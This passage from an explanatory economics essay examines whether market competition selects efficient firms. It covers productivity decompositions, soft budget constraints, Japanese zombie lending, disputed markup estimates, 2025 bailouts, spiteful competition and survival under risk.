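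| Measure and method | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor, starting values | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor, averages | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Labour, starting values | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Labour, averages | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |

Factories that stayed open accounted for most of the improvement. The between effect is small in every row, but net entry, the combined effect of openings and closures, contributes at least a quarter of the growth under every method.

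Much of net entry's contribution to productivity growth reflects general progress rather than selection. The formula compares factories that opened by 1987 with the 1977 average, which was easy to beat after ten years of better technology. New factories were about 9 per cent more productive than continuing factories had been in 1977, but the continuing factories had themselves improved by 10 per cent. If factories had opened and closed at random, net entry would still have contributed roughly its share of output, a little over a fifth.

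The closures alone give a better idea of how much removing weak producers raised productivity. Factories that closed had 22 per cent of output in 1977 and were about 4 per cent less productive than the survivors. Removing them would have raised average multifactor productivity by about 0.9 per cent, less than a tenth of the decade's growth. Foster and colleagues used regressions to estimate a productivity gap nearer 2 per cent, which would halve this effect. The gap in output per hour was much larger, at 17 per cent, so removing these factories would have raised average labour productivity by about 4 per cent, a fifth of its growth. Some of that gap is probably because the factories that closed had less machinery per worker.

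These figures are also for individual factories, so when a company closes its worst factory and expands its best, the decomposition counts head office's decision as reallocation.

### How many enter and how many leave

According to research that Foster and colleagues review, more than one in ten American jobs disappears each year, and a similar number appear. Only about 10 per cent of this movement is between narrowly defined industries, so most of it comes from some producers growing while their direct competitors shrink. In manufacturing, closures account for about 20 per cent of the jobs lost each year and openings for about 15 per cent of the jobs gained, which suggests that closures and openings each affect only one or two jobs in a hundred per year.

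In one comparison of American manufacturing, factories that closed between 1977 and 1987 accounted for 28 per cent of employment in 1977, and factories that opened in between accounted for 26 per cent in 1987. New firms disappear much faster than established ones. Dosi and colleagues cite a 2005 comparison of developed countries in which about half were gone within five years. At a constant rate, that means losing 13 per cent of the remaining firms each year. These figures come from the 1970s to the early 2000s, and they include firms that were sold or merged as well as firms that failed.

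Low productivity predicts closure, even among factories of the same size and age. Foster and colleagues followed factories that had opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, those that would close within ten years produced 17 per cent less per hour worked than established factories, while those that would survive produced 6 per cent less. By 1987 the survivors were less than 2 per cent behind, so selection had removed the weakest newcomers while the rest had improved through learning. For multifactor productivity, however, the 1977 difference between future survivors and future closures could have been due to chance.

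### Do more productive firms grow faster?

The between effect is a total for a whole industry, so it measures only indirectly whether productive firms grow. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) compared output per worker with sales growth for individual firms with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. Relative productivity typically explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in growth, but more than 20 per cent in a few Italian industries, including footwear and knitwear.

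In 2004, when firms in each Italian industry were ranked by productivity, those near the top produced 3 to 9 times as much per worker as those near the bottom, depending on the industry. A firm's relative productivity one year also predicted its relative productivity the next year very well. Productivity therefore varied enough and was stable enough for selection to act on, but firms' growth hardly responded to it.

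Bottazzi and colleagues also found that more productive firms earned clearly higher profit margins, but firms with higher margins grew no faster. In the bakery example, North spent its profit on an eleventh oven. Many real owners apparently do something else with the money, or can't find customers for more output. This is a serious problem for any theory in which the market works by giving efficient firms the means to expand.

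Dosi and colleagues then applied one method to 2000–2007 data on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The American firms were all listed on the stock exchange. In the median industry, the between effect contributed 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany. Relative productivity explained between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation in sales growth, more than in the earlier study.

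Nearly all of that came from changes in productivity. A firm whose productivity rose by 10 per cent sold about 2 per cent more that year, but a firm that stayed 10 per cent ahead of its industry grew hardly any faster than its rivals. The replicator equation instead predicts that a constant lead should produce growth year after year.

Even the effect of productivity changes on sales growth may not be selection. When a bakery gets a rush of orders, its existing staff sell more bread, so its measured productivity and sales rise together. Dosi and colleagues tested whether past sales growth predicted later productivity and concluded that this effect did not drive their results. But that test would not detect a rush of orders that raises both in the same year.

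### Why a weak correlation can hide strong selection

The share of variation in firms' growth that productivity explains is a poor measure of the strength of selection, because it also depends on how much growth varies for other reasons. In Dosi and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of French firms' log productivity was about 0.5, and that of their growth rates was about 0.2. If these firms grew one percentage point a year faster for every 10 per cent of extra productivity, productivity would explain $(0.1 \times 0.5/0.2)^2$, or about 6 per cent, of the variation in growth. Yet selection would raise average productivity by $0.1 \times 0.5^2$, or 2.5 per cent a year, which is more than the total growth of French manufacturing productivity, about 2 per cent a year from 1989 to 2004.

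The small between effects are therefore better evidence of weak selection than the low correlations. If selection accounted for 10 per cent of French growth, it added about 0.2 percentage points a year. Dividing that by the variance of 0.25 gives a selection coefficient of about 0.008. At that rate, a firm twice as productive as its rival would take about 125 years to double its size relative to the rival. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples and leaves out entry and exit, but France had the largest median between effect of the four countries.

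Dosi and colleagues suggest that competition may be stronger than these comparisons show, because official industries group together firms that do not compete. Fiat's small cars and Ferraris belong to the same industry but have different buyers. Ferrari's higher output per worker does not take customers from Fiat, but an improvement at Fiat may take customers from another maker of small cars. This would explain why changes in productivity matter more than levels. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require data on individual products.

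Firm size also makes some difference. The between effect accounted for a larger share of the contribution from firms with fewer than 250 employees than from larger firms in 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones. In France and Germany, the industries split almost evenly. Small firms may have less cash to survive a bad year and fewer products to offset a failure.

### Why the estimates disagree

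Across the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, the within effect accounted for between 23 and 100 per cent of multifactor productivity growth. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure a firm's share in different ways. In Italy, Bottazzi and colleagues found a between effect of 41 per cent of productivity growth when they measured shares by employment, and −30 per cent when they measured them by sales. In France, the figures were 63 and 12 per cent.

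The American steel industry shows the problem with using employment to measure market share. During the 1970s and 1980s, production shifted from large integrated mills to smaller ones, and many surviving mills shed workers. The average steelworker's mill had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Productivity rose, but the cross effect was −23 per cent of the growth in output per hour. It was negative because the mills that improved often employed fewer people, not because the market punished efficient mills. Miscounting a mill's hours can also make it look as if it lost share through efficiency, because an undercount makes the mill seem both smaller and more productive.

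Openings and closures accumulate, so studies find little net entry from one year to the next but a lot over ten years. Both European studies leave out net entry because their data cannot distinguish a firm that closed from one that merely stopped appearing in the records. Their finding of weak selection therefore applies only to firms that stayed in business.

Foster and colleagues inferred that reallocation contributes more to productivity growth in downturns. Using the method based on averages, they found that shifts in market share and net entry together supplied 51 per cent of multifactor productivity growth from 1977 to 1982, 22 per cent from 1982 to 1987, and 51 per cent from 1987 to 1992. The pattern looks different when these percentages are converted into percentage points of growth.

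| Period | Total growth | Within factories | Shifts of share and net entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1982–87 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 1987–92 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Reallocation added about 0.3 points a year in all three periods, but the factories' own measured improvement varied, either because they improved at different rates or because they ran closer to capacity in some periods. Reallocation's share of growth rose in recessions because everything else slowed down, while selection stayed about as strong as before. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that recessions make markets more selective.

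Dosi and colleagues found no sign that selection was stronger in the more lightly regulated markets of Britain and the United States than in France and Germany. The most competitive industries also varied by country. In textiles, for example, the between effect was 57 per cent in France and negative in the other three countries.

### Prices and quantities

Most studies calculate output by dividing a firm's revenue by a price index for its whole industry, so a firm that charges more looks more productive. Suppose a new bakery makes 12 loaves an hour and sells them for 0.80 each, while an old one makes 11 and sells them for 1.00. The new bakery is physically more productive, but a researcher with only revenue figures would rank it lower, because it takes in 9.60 an hour and the old one takes in 11.00.

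Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries in which they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately, which let them distinguish efficiency from demand. They found that physically productive factories tended to charge less, while factories with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Efficiency and strong demand each help a factory survive, but efficiency pushes its price down and strong demand pushes it up. Studies that measure productivity by revenue mix the two together and so understate how much each one matters.

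New factories were at least as physically efficient as old ones, but they sold at lower prices because fewer customers wanted their products. Revenue figures therefore make new factories look less efficient than they are and understate how much they add to productivity. This also helps explain how a less efficient producer can stay in business. An old bakery with loyal customers can make a profit even if it wastes more flour than the new bakery across the street.

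Choosing a different revenue measure would not solve the problem. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, found that several such measures had similar relationships with growth and survival in American manufacturing data. The European studies also rely on industry-wide price indexes, so some of the weak selection they report may come from the measurements. But correcting for prices would not by itself explain why firms with high profit margins failed to grow faster, since a profit margin already reflects the price a firm can charge.

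### Sorting or cumulative selection?

There is good evidence that markets sort firms. Markets remove many new firms within a few years, the less productive ones are more likely to go, and their departure raises average productivity. The gain is modest, though, and there is little sign that it grows through repeated copying of the best firms. If new factories closely copied the best existing ones, they should start well above the industry average. In the American data, factories that had opened since 1977 had about the same multifactor productivity in 1987 as those that had stayed open throughout that period. Even when productivity was measured by physical output, new factories were at most slightly ahead.

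Better firms also outgrow their rivals too slowly for growth to contribute much to selection. If a firm twice as productive as its rival takes a century or more to double its relative size, technology and management will have changed many times before selection has much effect. This supports Yudkowsky's view that competition among firms did not build their complicated designs, at least where the firm itself is what multiplies.

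Routines may still evolve faster than firms, but a decomposition cannot show whether they do, because the within effect combines improvements that firms copy with those they invent. This effect is the largest part of measured productivity growth, and it could include a great deal of cumulative selection among routines or almost none.

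## What happens when losses do not close a firm?

Selection is slow partly because a badly run firm doesn't always have to close. Suppose the only bakery on an island spends 1.20 on each loaf, while efficient bakeries elsewhere spend 1.00. It charges 1.50, so it makes a profit despite the waste. It can do this because it has market power, the ability to keep a price well above cost without losing most customers to rivals. If a ferry starts bringing in bread that sells for 1.05, the bakery begins to lose money, and the island's council may bail it out by paying its debts, which prevents one exit. But the baker may have expected the council to pay all along, and so built an oven the island didn't need and never looked for cheaper flour. In that case the bakery has a soft budget constraint, a firm's justified expectation that someone will cover its losses, which changes what the firm does before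 any loss occurs.

In the Price equation, market power flattens the slope relating waste to growth, and a bailout raises one firm's growth factor from zero to nearly one. A soft budget constraint also affects the second term, because firms that expect a rescue become more wasteful.

### Why a lender pays for a bad project

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" in 1979 to explain how state-owned firms behaved under socialism. These firms knew the state would cover their losses and save them from bankruptcy, so they paid little attention to profit, and inefficient enterprises multiplied. Most explanations for why the state did this were political, such as its wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows that a lender who cares only about profit can create the same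 problem.

In their model, entrepreneurs know whether their projects are good or bad, but a bank finds out only after it has lent. Suppose a good project costs 1 and returns 1.5 within a year. A bad project also costs 1 but returns nothing unless the bank lends another 1, after which it returns 1.3. The bank loses 1 if it stops after the first loan but only 0.7 in total if it makes the second, so it lends again. An entrepreneur with a bad project gains a little from finishing it, in perks and reputation, but would be worse off than if he had never started should the bank cut it short. Entrepreneurs with bad projects therefore apply for the first loan if they expect to get the second.

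Suppose a bank lends to 100 entrepreneurs, 80 of whom have good projects. It earns 40 on these and loses 14 on the other 20, for a net profit of 26. If it could commit to never lending twice to the same project, the 20 would not apply, and it would earn 40. But the threat to stop isn't credible, because everyone knows that the bank will prefer to continue once the first loan is spent. A state bank that also counts the entrepreneur's benefit from finishing would be even more willing to lend again.

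Dividing the money among several banks can make the threat credible. Suppose a finished bad project is worth either 3.25 or nothing, and the first bank can raise the odds of success by supervising it. With a single bank, the best level of supervision costs 1.3 and gives an 80 per cent chance of success, so the expected return after that cost is 1.3. Now suppose the first bank has no money left, so a second bank must make the second loan, and it can't see how well the first one supervised. If the second bank assumes an 80 per cent chance, it needs a repayment of 1.25 from a successful project to break even. The first bank then keeps only 2 of the 3.25 and has less reason to supervise. If the cost of each further unit of probability rises at a steady rate, the first bank will aim for a 49 per cent chance. The second bank can foresee this and will ask for 2.03, which lowers the chance to 30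 per cent. It would then need 3.33, more than the project can return, so it refuses to lend. Entrepreneurs with bad projects can foresee the refusal, so they don't apply.

Dewatripont and Maskin find that when investors are free to form banks of any size, small banks, meaning those short of ready money, can drive out large ones. This happens because small banks don't attract bad projects. In that case, competition among lenders selects the ones that impose a harder test on firms. On this account, a socialist state has trouble refusing firms money because it can always print more.

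The model's weakest assumption is that the single bank can't build a reputation. A bank that meets hundreds of borrowers might give up 0.3 on one bad project to deter many others, each of which would cost it 0.7. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, acknowledges that the model assumes, without explaining why, that such reputations fail.

Maskin also describes a model by Ilya Segal in which market power creates a soft budget constraint. Suppose the island's bakery could make a free improvement and earn 2. Without the improvement it loses 1, but the islanders would lose 8 if it closed. If the bakery can bargain for a subsidy of 4, half the islanders' loss, it ends up with 3 and does better by staying inefficient. This strategy wouldn't work if the island had fifty bakeries and needed only five. If most bakeries refused to improve, each would have only a small chance of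 a subsidy, and one that improved could be sure of a profit.

### Japan's zombie firms

The best-known evidence on what happens when lenders help failing firms stay open comes from Japan. Share prices there fell by about 60 per cent in the three years after 1989, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992, leaving many borrowers unable to repay their banks. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) reports that the banks often kept lending to them because recognizing the losses might have pushed the banks below the minimum capital regulators required. A bank usually had to set aside 70 per cent of a loan it classed as at risk, but at most 15 per cent if it restructured the loan on easier terms. The government also pressed banks to lend more to small and medium-sized firms.

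Caballero and colleagues call insolvent borrowers that survived this way zombies. They identified zombies by interest payments alone. For each listed firm, they estimated the least interest an excellent borrower would have paid, and counted the firm as a zombie if it paid less. They left profits and productivity out of the definition because including them would have automatically made industries with many zombies look unproductive. By the early 2000s, about 30 per cent of the listed firms in their sample were zombies, and these firms held about 15 per cent of the assets.

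Zombies hurt healthy rivals by holding down prices and keeping workers whom other firms could have hired. In data on roughly 2,000 firms a year from 1981 to 2002, when zombies' share of an industry's assets was 10 percentage points higher, a healthy firm's annual investment was lower by about 2.3 per cent of its capital, and its employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. Over ten years, the typical healthy wholesaler invested less than it would have if zombies had stayed as rare as they were before 1993. The shortfall was equal to 43 per cent of its capital, or more than three and a half years of its normal investment.

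An industry in trouble would have more zombies and less investment even if zombies did no harm. Caballero and colleagues therefore also estimated only the amount by which healthy firms did worse than zombies in the same industry and year. This reduces the wholesalers' estimated loss to 17 per cent of capital. The result for investment holds up well in most of their checks, but the result for employment becomes weak once they account for each firm's sales growth. The comparison can also mislead because the weakest healthy firms become zombies in a bad year, which changes the average of both groups even if neither affects the other. The evidence that zombies reduced their rivals' investment is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

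In some industries, selection may even have favored less productive firms. Caballero and colleagues cite two studies which found that the firms leaving many Japanese industries were more productive than those that stayed. But they also cite a study of small Japanese firms in which poor performers paid higher interest and were more likely to exit. The banks may have protected mainly large borrowers, or those with which they had close ties. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that a troubled firm's main bank was more likely to lend to it than other banks were, especially if the main bank was itself weak.

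The Japanese studies show long and repeated bailouts. They are weaker evidence of a soft budget constraint, because they do not show that the expectation of a bank rescue led firms to choose worse projects in the 1980s.

Later research, which usually defines zombies differently, suggests that the problem spread beyond Japan. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2018 that zombies had risen from about 2 per cent of listed firms in 14 advanced economies in the late 1980s to about 12 per cent in 2016. They counted firms at least ten years old whose profits had not covered their interest payments for three years in a row. Such a firm may be surviving on subsidized loans, but it may also be selling assets or raising money from hopeful shareholders, so the two definitions are not interchangeable.

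### Have margins grown?

A wasteful firm can survive without a rescue if its markup is high enough. The markup is the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of producing one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, while the median did not change. The rise came mostly from firms whose markups were already high, and from sales shifting towards them. The average profit rate also rose, from 1 to 8 per cent.

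Nobody can observe the cost of one more unit directly, so the method estimates markups from company accounts. It divides a firm's sales by its cost of goods sold (roughly, its direct production costs) and multiplies the result by the percentage by which output rises when this spending rises by 1 per cent. If a firm sells goods for 150 that cost it 100, and 1 per cent more spending raises output by 0.85 per cent, its markup is 1.275.

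Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original code had dropped 27 per cent of the available observations, an omission the article did not disclose. Most of these observations came from firms that did not report selling and administrative expenses separately, although the main method doesn't use that figure. With the dropped observations restored and financial firms excluded, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

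Benkard and colleagues leave out financial firms because their accounts include interest received in sales but usually don't include interest paid in the cost of goods sold. This produces absurd estimates, such as a markup for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, that rises from 267 to 2,130 per cent in five years.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied that the new results came entirely from a few unusual drug companies. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got much the same result. This seems convincing, and it leaves little support for a large rise in markups across the economy, at least from this method and these data. Both sides still find that sales shifted towards firms with high markups, but the average markup within firms, which rose in the original study, fell in the corrected sample.

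### Concentration as the result of selection

Sales may have shifted towards high-markup firms because those firms were more efficient. Suppose all bread sells for 1.00. Most bakeries spend 0.95 on each extra loaf, a markup of 1.05, while a new automated chain spends 0.60, a markup of 1.67. If the chain's share of sales grows from 10 to 50 per cent, the average markup rises from 1.11 to 1.36, although nobody has raised a price. The chain may also need its margin to pay for its machines, which the 0.60 doesn't include.

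Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, call this reading "competition-in-action" and contrast it with a decline in competition. They argue that one cannot distinguish the two using economy-wide figures on markups and concentration. Concentration figures also often cover the wrong market. If ten towns have two local bakeries each, and three chains replace them all by opening a shop in every town, the number of bakery companies in the country falls from twenty to three, but customers in each town can choose among three instead of two.

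Case studies support both readings to some extent. Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power* reviews long-run studies of individual industries and concludes that most of the change came from technology. A reply on ProMarket argues that better technology doesn't rule out weaker competition, and that nobody can measure which has mattered more. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, allow for both causes in one model. They find that reallocation and selection made Americans better off between 1980 and 2016, but that losses from high prices and overhead costs outweighed these gains, leaving welfare 9 per cent lower. They fitted the model to the rise in markups, so the 9 per cent depends on estimates that are now disputed.

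Efficient firms' success can weaken later selection, even if they won their position fairly. The automated chain could let its costs rise from 0.60 to 0.80 per loaf and still undercut any rival that spends 0.95. Its owners would want to prevent this, since they would lose the difference, but competition would not force them to. So a market can select strongly for efficiency for a decade and then only weakly until a better rival enters.

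### Can a lenient test be better?

A strict test also closes firms that would have succeeded later. A firm sometimes has to lose money before it can become more profitable, much as Alchian's near-sighted grasshopper sometimes has to go down before it can climb higher, but a firm with no reserves can't survive the losses.

Dewatripont and Maskin add such cases to their model. Suppose the 80 good entrepreneurs can choose between the quick project that gains 0.5 and a slow one that costs 2 and returns 4. After a year, a bank can't distinguish the valuable slow projects from the bad ones. If banks refuse all second loans, the good entrepreneurs choose quick projects, for a total gain of 40. If banks grant second loans, the good entrepreneurs choose slow projects and gain 160. The 20 bad projects also go ahead, but even if each cost 2 and returned nothing, the total gain would be 120. In this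 worst case, granting second loans produces a larger total gain than refusing them whenever each slow project returns more than 3.

Either policy can sustain itself. When banks are strict, only bad entrepreneurs have slow projects, so it makes sense to refuse them, whereas when banks are patient, most slow projects are good and deserve a second loan. An economy can therefore get stuck with short-term projects even though patience would make everyone better off. Dewatripont and Maskin suggested that Britain and the United States resembled the strict case, and Germany and Japan the patient one. They first wrote this in 1990, as Japanese share prices were collapsing. Within a few years, the close relationships that had let Japanese banks finance long projects were also helping them keep zombie firms open.

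The argument for slack seems right when good slow projects are common or very valuable and someone eventually stops the bad ones, but it doesn't justify leniency in general. The island's bakery, for example, has plenty of slack, but nothing makes it use that slack for experiments.

### Rescues and long losses in 2025

British Steel is an example of a bailout. In April 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which it said were losing about £700,000 a day. In one day, Parliament passed an emergency law that let ministers take control and keep the furnaces running. The state had already kept the works open after the company collapsed in 2019. Repeated bailouts can turn into a soft budget constraint because, after two rescues in six years, managers and suppliers have some reason to expect another.

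In September 2025 the British government offered to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion to the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack halted its production. The company had been profitable, so its closure would have been little evidence of how well it made cars. A guarantee like this can make selection more accurate by removing the effect of an accident, but it also gives firms less reason to prepare for the next attack.

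The American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants it had already awarded. Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 but was not about to close, so this was not a bailout in the sense used here. It may still have softened Intel's budget constraint, if managers and lenders now expect the government to protect its investment. In a model Maskin describes, the size of the state's stake affects how easily it can influence a firm. Suppose the government wants to keep open a factory that reduces profit by 10. If the state owns 90 per cent of the firm and the managers own the rest, compensating the managers for their share of the loss costs 1. If the state owns 10 per cent, it costs 9. A small stake therefore doesn't let a government buy unprofitable decisions cheaply, although governments have other ways to press a company.

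A business with large margins can also cover losses elsewhere in the same firm. Meta's headset division, Reality Labs, lost about $19 billion in 2025, and the company's advertising business covered it. An independent headset maker with the same results would have had to persuade outsiders to fund its losses. Meta may be wasting the money or funding a valuable but slow project, and its ability to cover the losses is not evidence for either.

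OpenAI, which was spending far more than it earned, announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025. Investors who plan in advance to pay for years of losses judge a firm by its expected profit instead of its present profit. This is not a soft budget constraint by Maskin's definition, which requires a firm to extract more money than its funder would have thought worthwhile at the start. The constraint becomes soft if the investors later pay only because stopping would waste what they have already spent, like the bank that lends a second 1 to get back 1.3. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which is happening.

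In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, then said the company was not seeking a government backstop. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and pointed out that the country had at least five major companies building AI models, so others could replace one that failed. The same reasoning applies in Segal's model, where a government can refuse to subsidize one bakery because it has others. The refusal would be less credible if many businesses came to depend on one supplier they could not easily replace, or if several of the companies ran out of money at once.

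## Does competition favour the firms that maximize profit?

Suppose no government or patient lender covers losses, so every firm has to live on what it earns. Friedman thought the firms that survived would behave as if they maximized profit. Blume and Easley describe a market in which he is right. Each firm has a single owner, who can save only by reinvesting in it. Nobody faces any risk, everyone foresees prices correctly, and no firm is big enough to move a price. If one owner earns 12 per cent a year on the money in the firm, another earns 10 per cent, and both reinvest the same share of their revenue, the size of the more profitable firm relative to the other grows by 1.8 per cent a year. After a century, that ratio is six times what it was at the start.

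Even in this market, a less profitable firm can outgrow a more profitable one if its owner is more patient and reinvests more. If the more profitable firm's owner reinvests 90 per cent of revenue and the less profitable firm's owner reinvests 93 per cent, the firms grow by 0.8 and 2.3 per cent a year respectively. The result therefore holds only between firms whose owners are equally patient. Its other assumptions are harder to accept, because real firms affect prices, take risks and depend on outsiders who see only part of what they do.

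### Ahead of the rival, but poorer

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both produce 30 units, the price is 40 and each firm makes a profit of 30 × 30 = 900. Neither can do better by changing only its own output, because a firm that produces $q$ against a rival's 30 earns $q(60 - q)$, which is highest at 30. If one firm raises its output to 45, the price falls to 25, and that firm earns 675 while its rival earns 450. The firm's profit is 225 lower than before, but it is now higher than its rival's.

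A firm that gives up profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it may lower its rivals' chances by more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this behaviour "spiteful" and uses it to show that Friedman's claim can fail when firms have market power.

No rival can get ahead of a firm that produces 45. If the rival produces $q$, the price is $55 - q$, so both firms make $45 - q$ on each unit. The lead of the firm producing 45 is

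$$45(45 - q) - q(45 - q) = (45 - q)^2$$

which is never negative. When the rival produces less than 45, the price is above cost and the firm that sells more earns more. When the rival produces more than 45, the price is below cost and the firm that sells more loses more. If both produce 45, the price equals the unit cost and neither earns anything. Economists call this the Walrasian outcome and usually associate it with large numbers of competitors, but here two are enough.

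Firms can end up at the output where neither earns a profit without any spite, by copying whoever earned the most. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms that do this and occasionally try a different output at random. Suppose both firms produce 30 and one tries 45. It earns more than the other, which then copies it, and both earn nothing. If one of them tries 30 again, it earns 450 instead of nothing, but its rival earns 675, so it goes back to 45. A single experiment can move the pair to 45 from any other shared output, but no single experiment can move them away from 45 for good. If experiments are rare, the firms therefore spend nearly all their time there.

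Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, prove that this result fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. If both firms produce 45 but one has a unit cost of 9 instead of 10, that firm can cut its output to 40, which raises the price to 15. It then earns 240 against its rival's 225, so the rival copies the cut. Further small steps can take the pair to any shared output. In their laboratory markets, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted behaviour well. Experimental subjects may not keep imitating for ever. Those studied by Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues were attracted to imitation only at first. They had good reason to try something else, since two firms like those in the town would earn 1,012.5 each if both produced 22.5.

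Earning more than its rival does not always help a firm survive. Alchian's test is whether profits are positive, so firms earning 675 and 450 both pass. But if each firm also has fixed costs of 500 a year, both earn 400 after fixed costs when they produce 30 units each. When one firm moves to 45 units, it earns 175 and its rival loses 50 a year. If the rival runs out of money, the aggressive firm becomes the only one in town and earns 1,525 without changing its output, because a profit-maximizing monopolist would also produce 45. If the rival stays and maximizes its own profit, it will cut its output to 22.5, and the aggressive firm will earn 1,012.5 before fixed costs, up from the original 900. Moving to 45 may therefore maximize the firm's profit over ten years, even if it looks spiteful in the first.

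The result also depends on which firms are compared. A bank that lends to the most profitable firms in the country will prefer those earning 900 in towns without spite to the spiteful firm earning 675. The spiteful firm then beats its local rival but loses to firms in other towns, much as self-serving employees can get ahead inside a firm that is losing to its competitors. Having more competitors also weakens the effect of spite. With nine firms in the town, the profit-maximizing output is 9 each, only slightly below the Walrasian output of 10.

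The same logic that benefits customers through lower prices also applies to contests that help nobody. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result on imitation to the use of a common resource, such as a fishery, and to rent-seeking, in which firms spend money to win a prize. Suppose a government splits a subsidy of 100 between two firms in proportion to their spending on lobbying. If both spend 25, each gains 25 after lobbying costs. If one raises its spending to 50, it gains only 16.7, but that is still more than its rival's 8.3. Firms that copy whichever firm gains more end up spending 50 each, and the lobbying uses up the whole subsidy.

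### Growing on average and dwindling in practice

Risk can also keep a firm from surviving even when its expected profit is positive. Suppose that every year a firm's capital is multiplied by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the firm's expected growth is 5 per cent a year. But a good year and a bad year together multiply its capital by 0.8, and over a long period the firm will have about as many bad years as good ones. The table shows what happens to many such firms, each starting with 100.

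| Years | Average capital | Capital of the middle firm | Firms larger than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 265 | 11 | 25% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.0014 | 3% |

A few very lucky firms account for the high average. After 20 years, the luckiest 2 per cent are expected to hold about two-thirds of all the capital.

A more cautious firm risks only a fifth of its capital each year and keeps the rest safe, so its capital is multiplied by 1.12 or 0.9. Its expected growth is only 1 per cent a year, but a good year and a bad year together leave it 0.8 per cent larger, and after a century the median firm of this type is about one and a half times its original size. Long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithm of the yearly multiplier, which is negative for the bold firm and positive for the cautious one. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that markets select investors who maximize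 this average.

An investor who spreads money equally over a thousand bold firms, and rebalances every year, will still earn close to 5 per cent a year if the firms' returns are independent, even though nearly all the firms shrink over time. Spreading the money does not help if the same recession hits them all. So whether a market favours bold firms depends on who supplies the capital and how correlated the firms' risks are.

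Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, go further and prove that a profit-maximizing firm is certain to fail eventually. In their model, a firm's earnings vary at random, what it does not pay out adds to its capital, and it fails if its capital falls to zero. They define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the rate of interest, rather than as earnings, because a firm that maximized earnings would never pay its owners anything.

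When a firm is close to failure, an extra pound in reserve is worth more than a pound to its owners, because it may prevent that failure. Each further pound is worth less, until at some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner call the barrier, it is worth exactly a pound. The profit-maximizing policy is to pay out nothing while capital is below the barrier and to pay out any capital above it. If the managers can also choose how much risk to take, they concentrate on survival when capital is nearly gone, and at the barrier they choose the option with the highest average earnings, however risky. Since the firm's capital never rises above the barrier, a long enough run of losses will eventually wipe it out.

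A firm can escape this by holding back more. If it earns $m$ a year on average with variance $s$, starts with capital $y$ and pays out a steady amount $w$ that is less than $m$, its chance of never failing is

$$1 - e^{-2(m - w)y/s}$$

For a bakery that earns 10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a barrier of about 84,000 when the interest rate is 5 per cent. The table compares this bakery with an identical one that also starts with 84,000 but pays out a steady 5,000 a year.

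| Chance of failing | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing bakery | 13% | 56% | 100% |
| Cautious bakery | 9% | 12% | 12% |

If ten bakeries of each type open every year, the number of profit maximizers eventually levels off at about 1,200, because each lasts about 120 years on average. The number of cautious bakeries keeps growing by almost nine a year, so in the very long run nearly all the bakeries are cautious.

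Investors may still fund a cautious firm if its payouts are worth more than they put in. The cautious bakery's payouts are worth about 94,000 at the start, less than the profit-maximizing bakery's 200,000 but more than the 84,000 that investors put in. Dutta and Radner argue that firms differ in quality and that the worst firm to get funding sets the return investors can demand. A founder with a better firm can offer that return and use the surplus for caution. Founders lose this freedom only if others can copy the best firm instantly and without limit, since investors would then have no reason to accept less than the best return.

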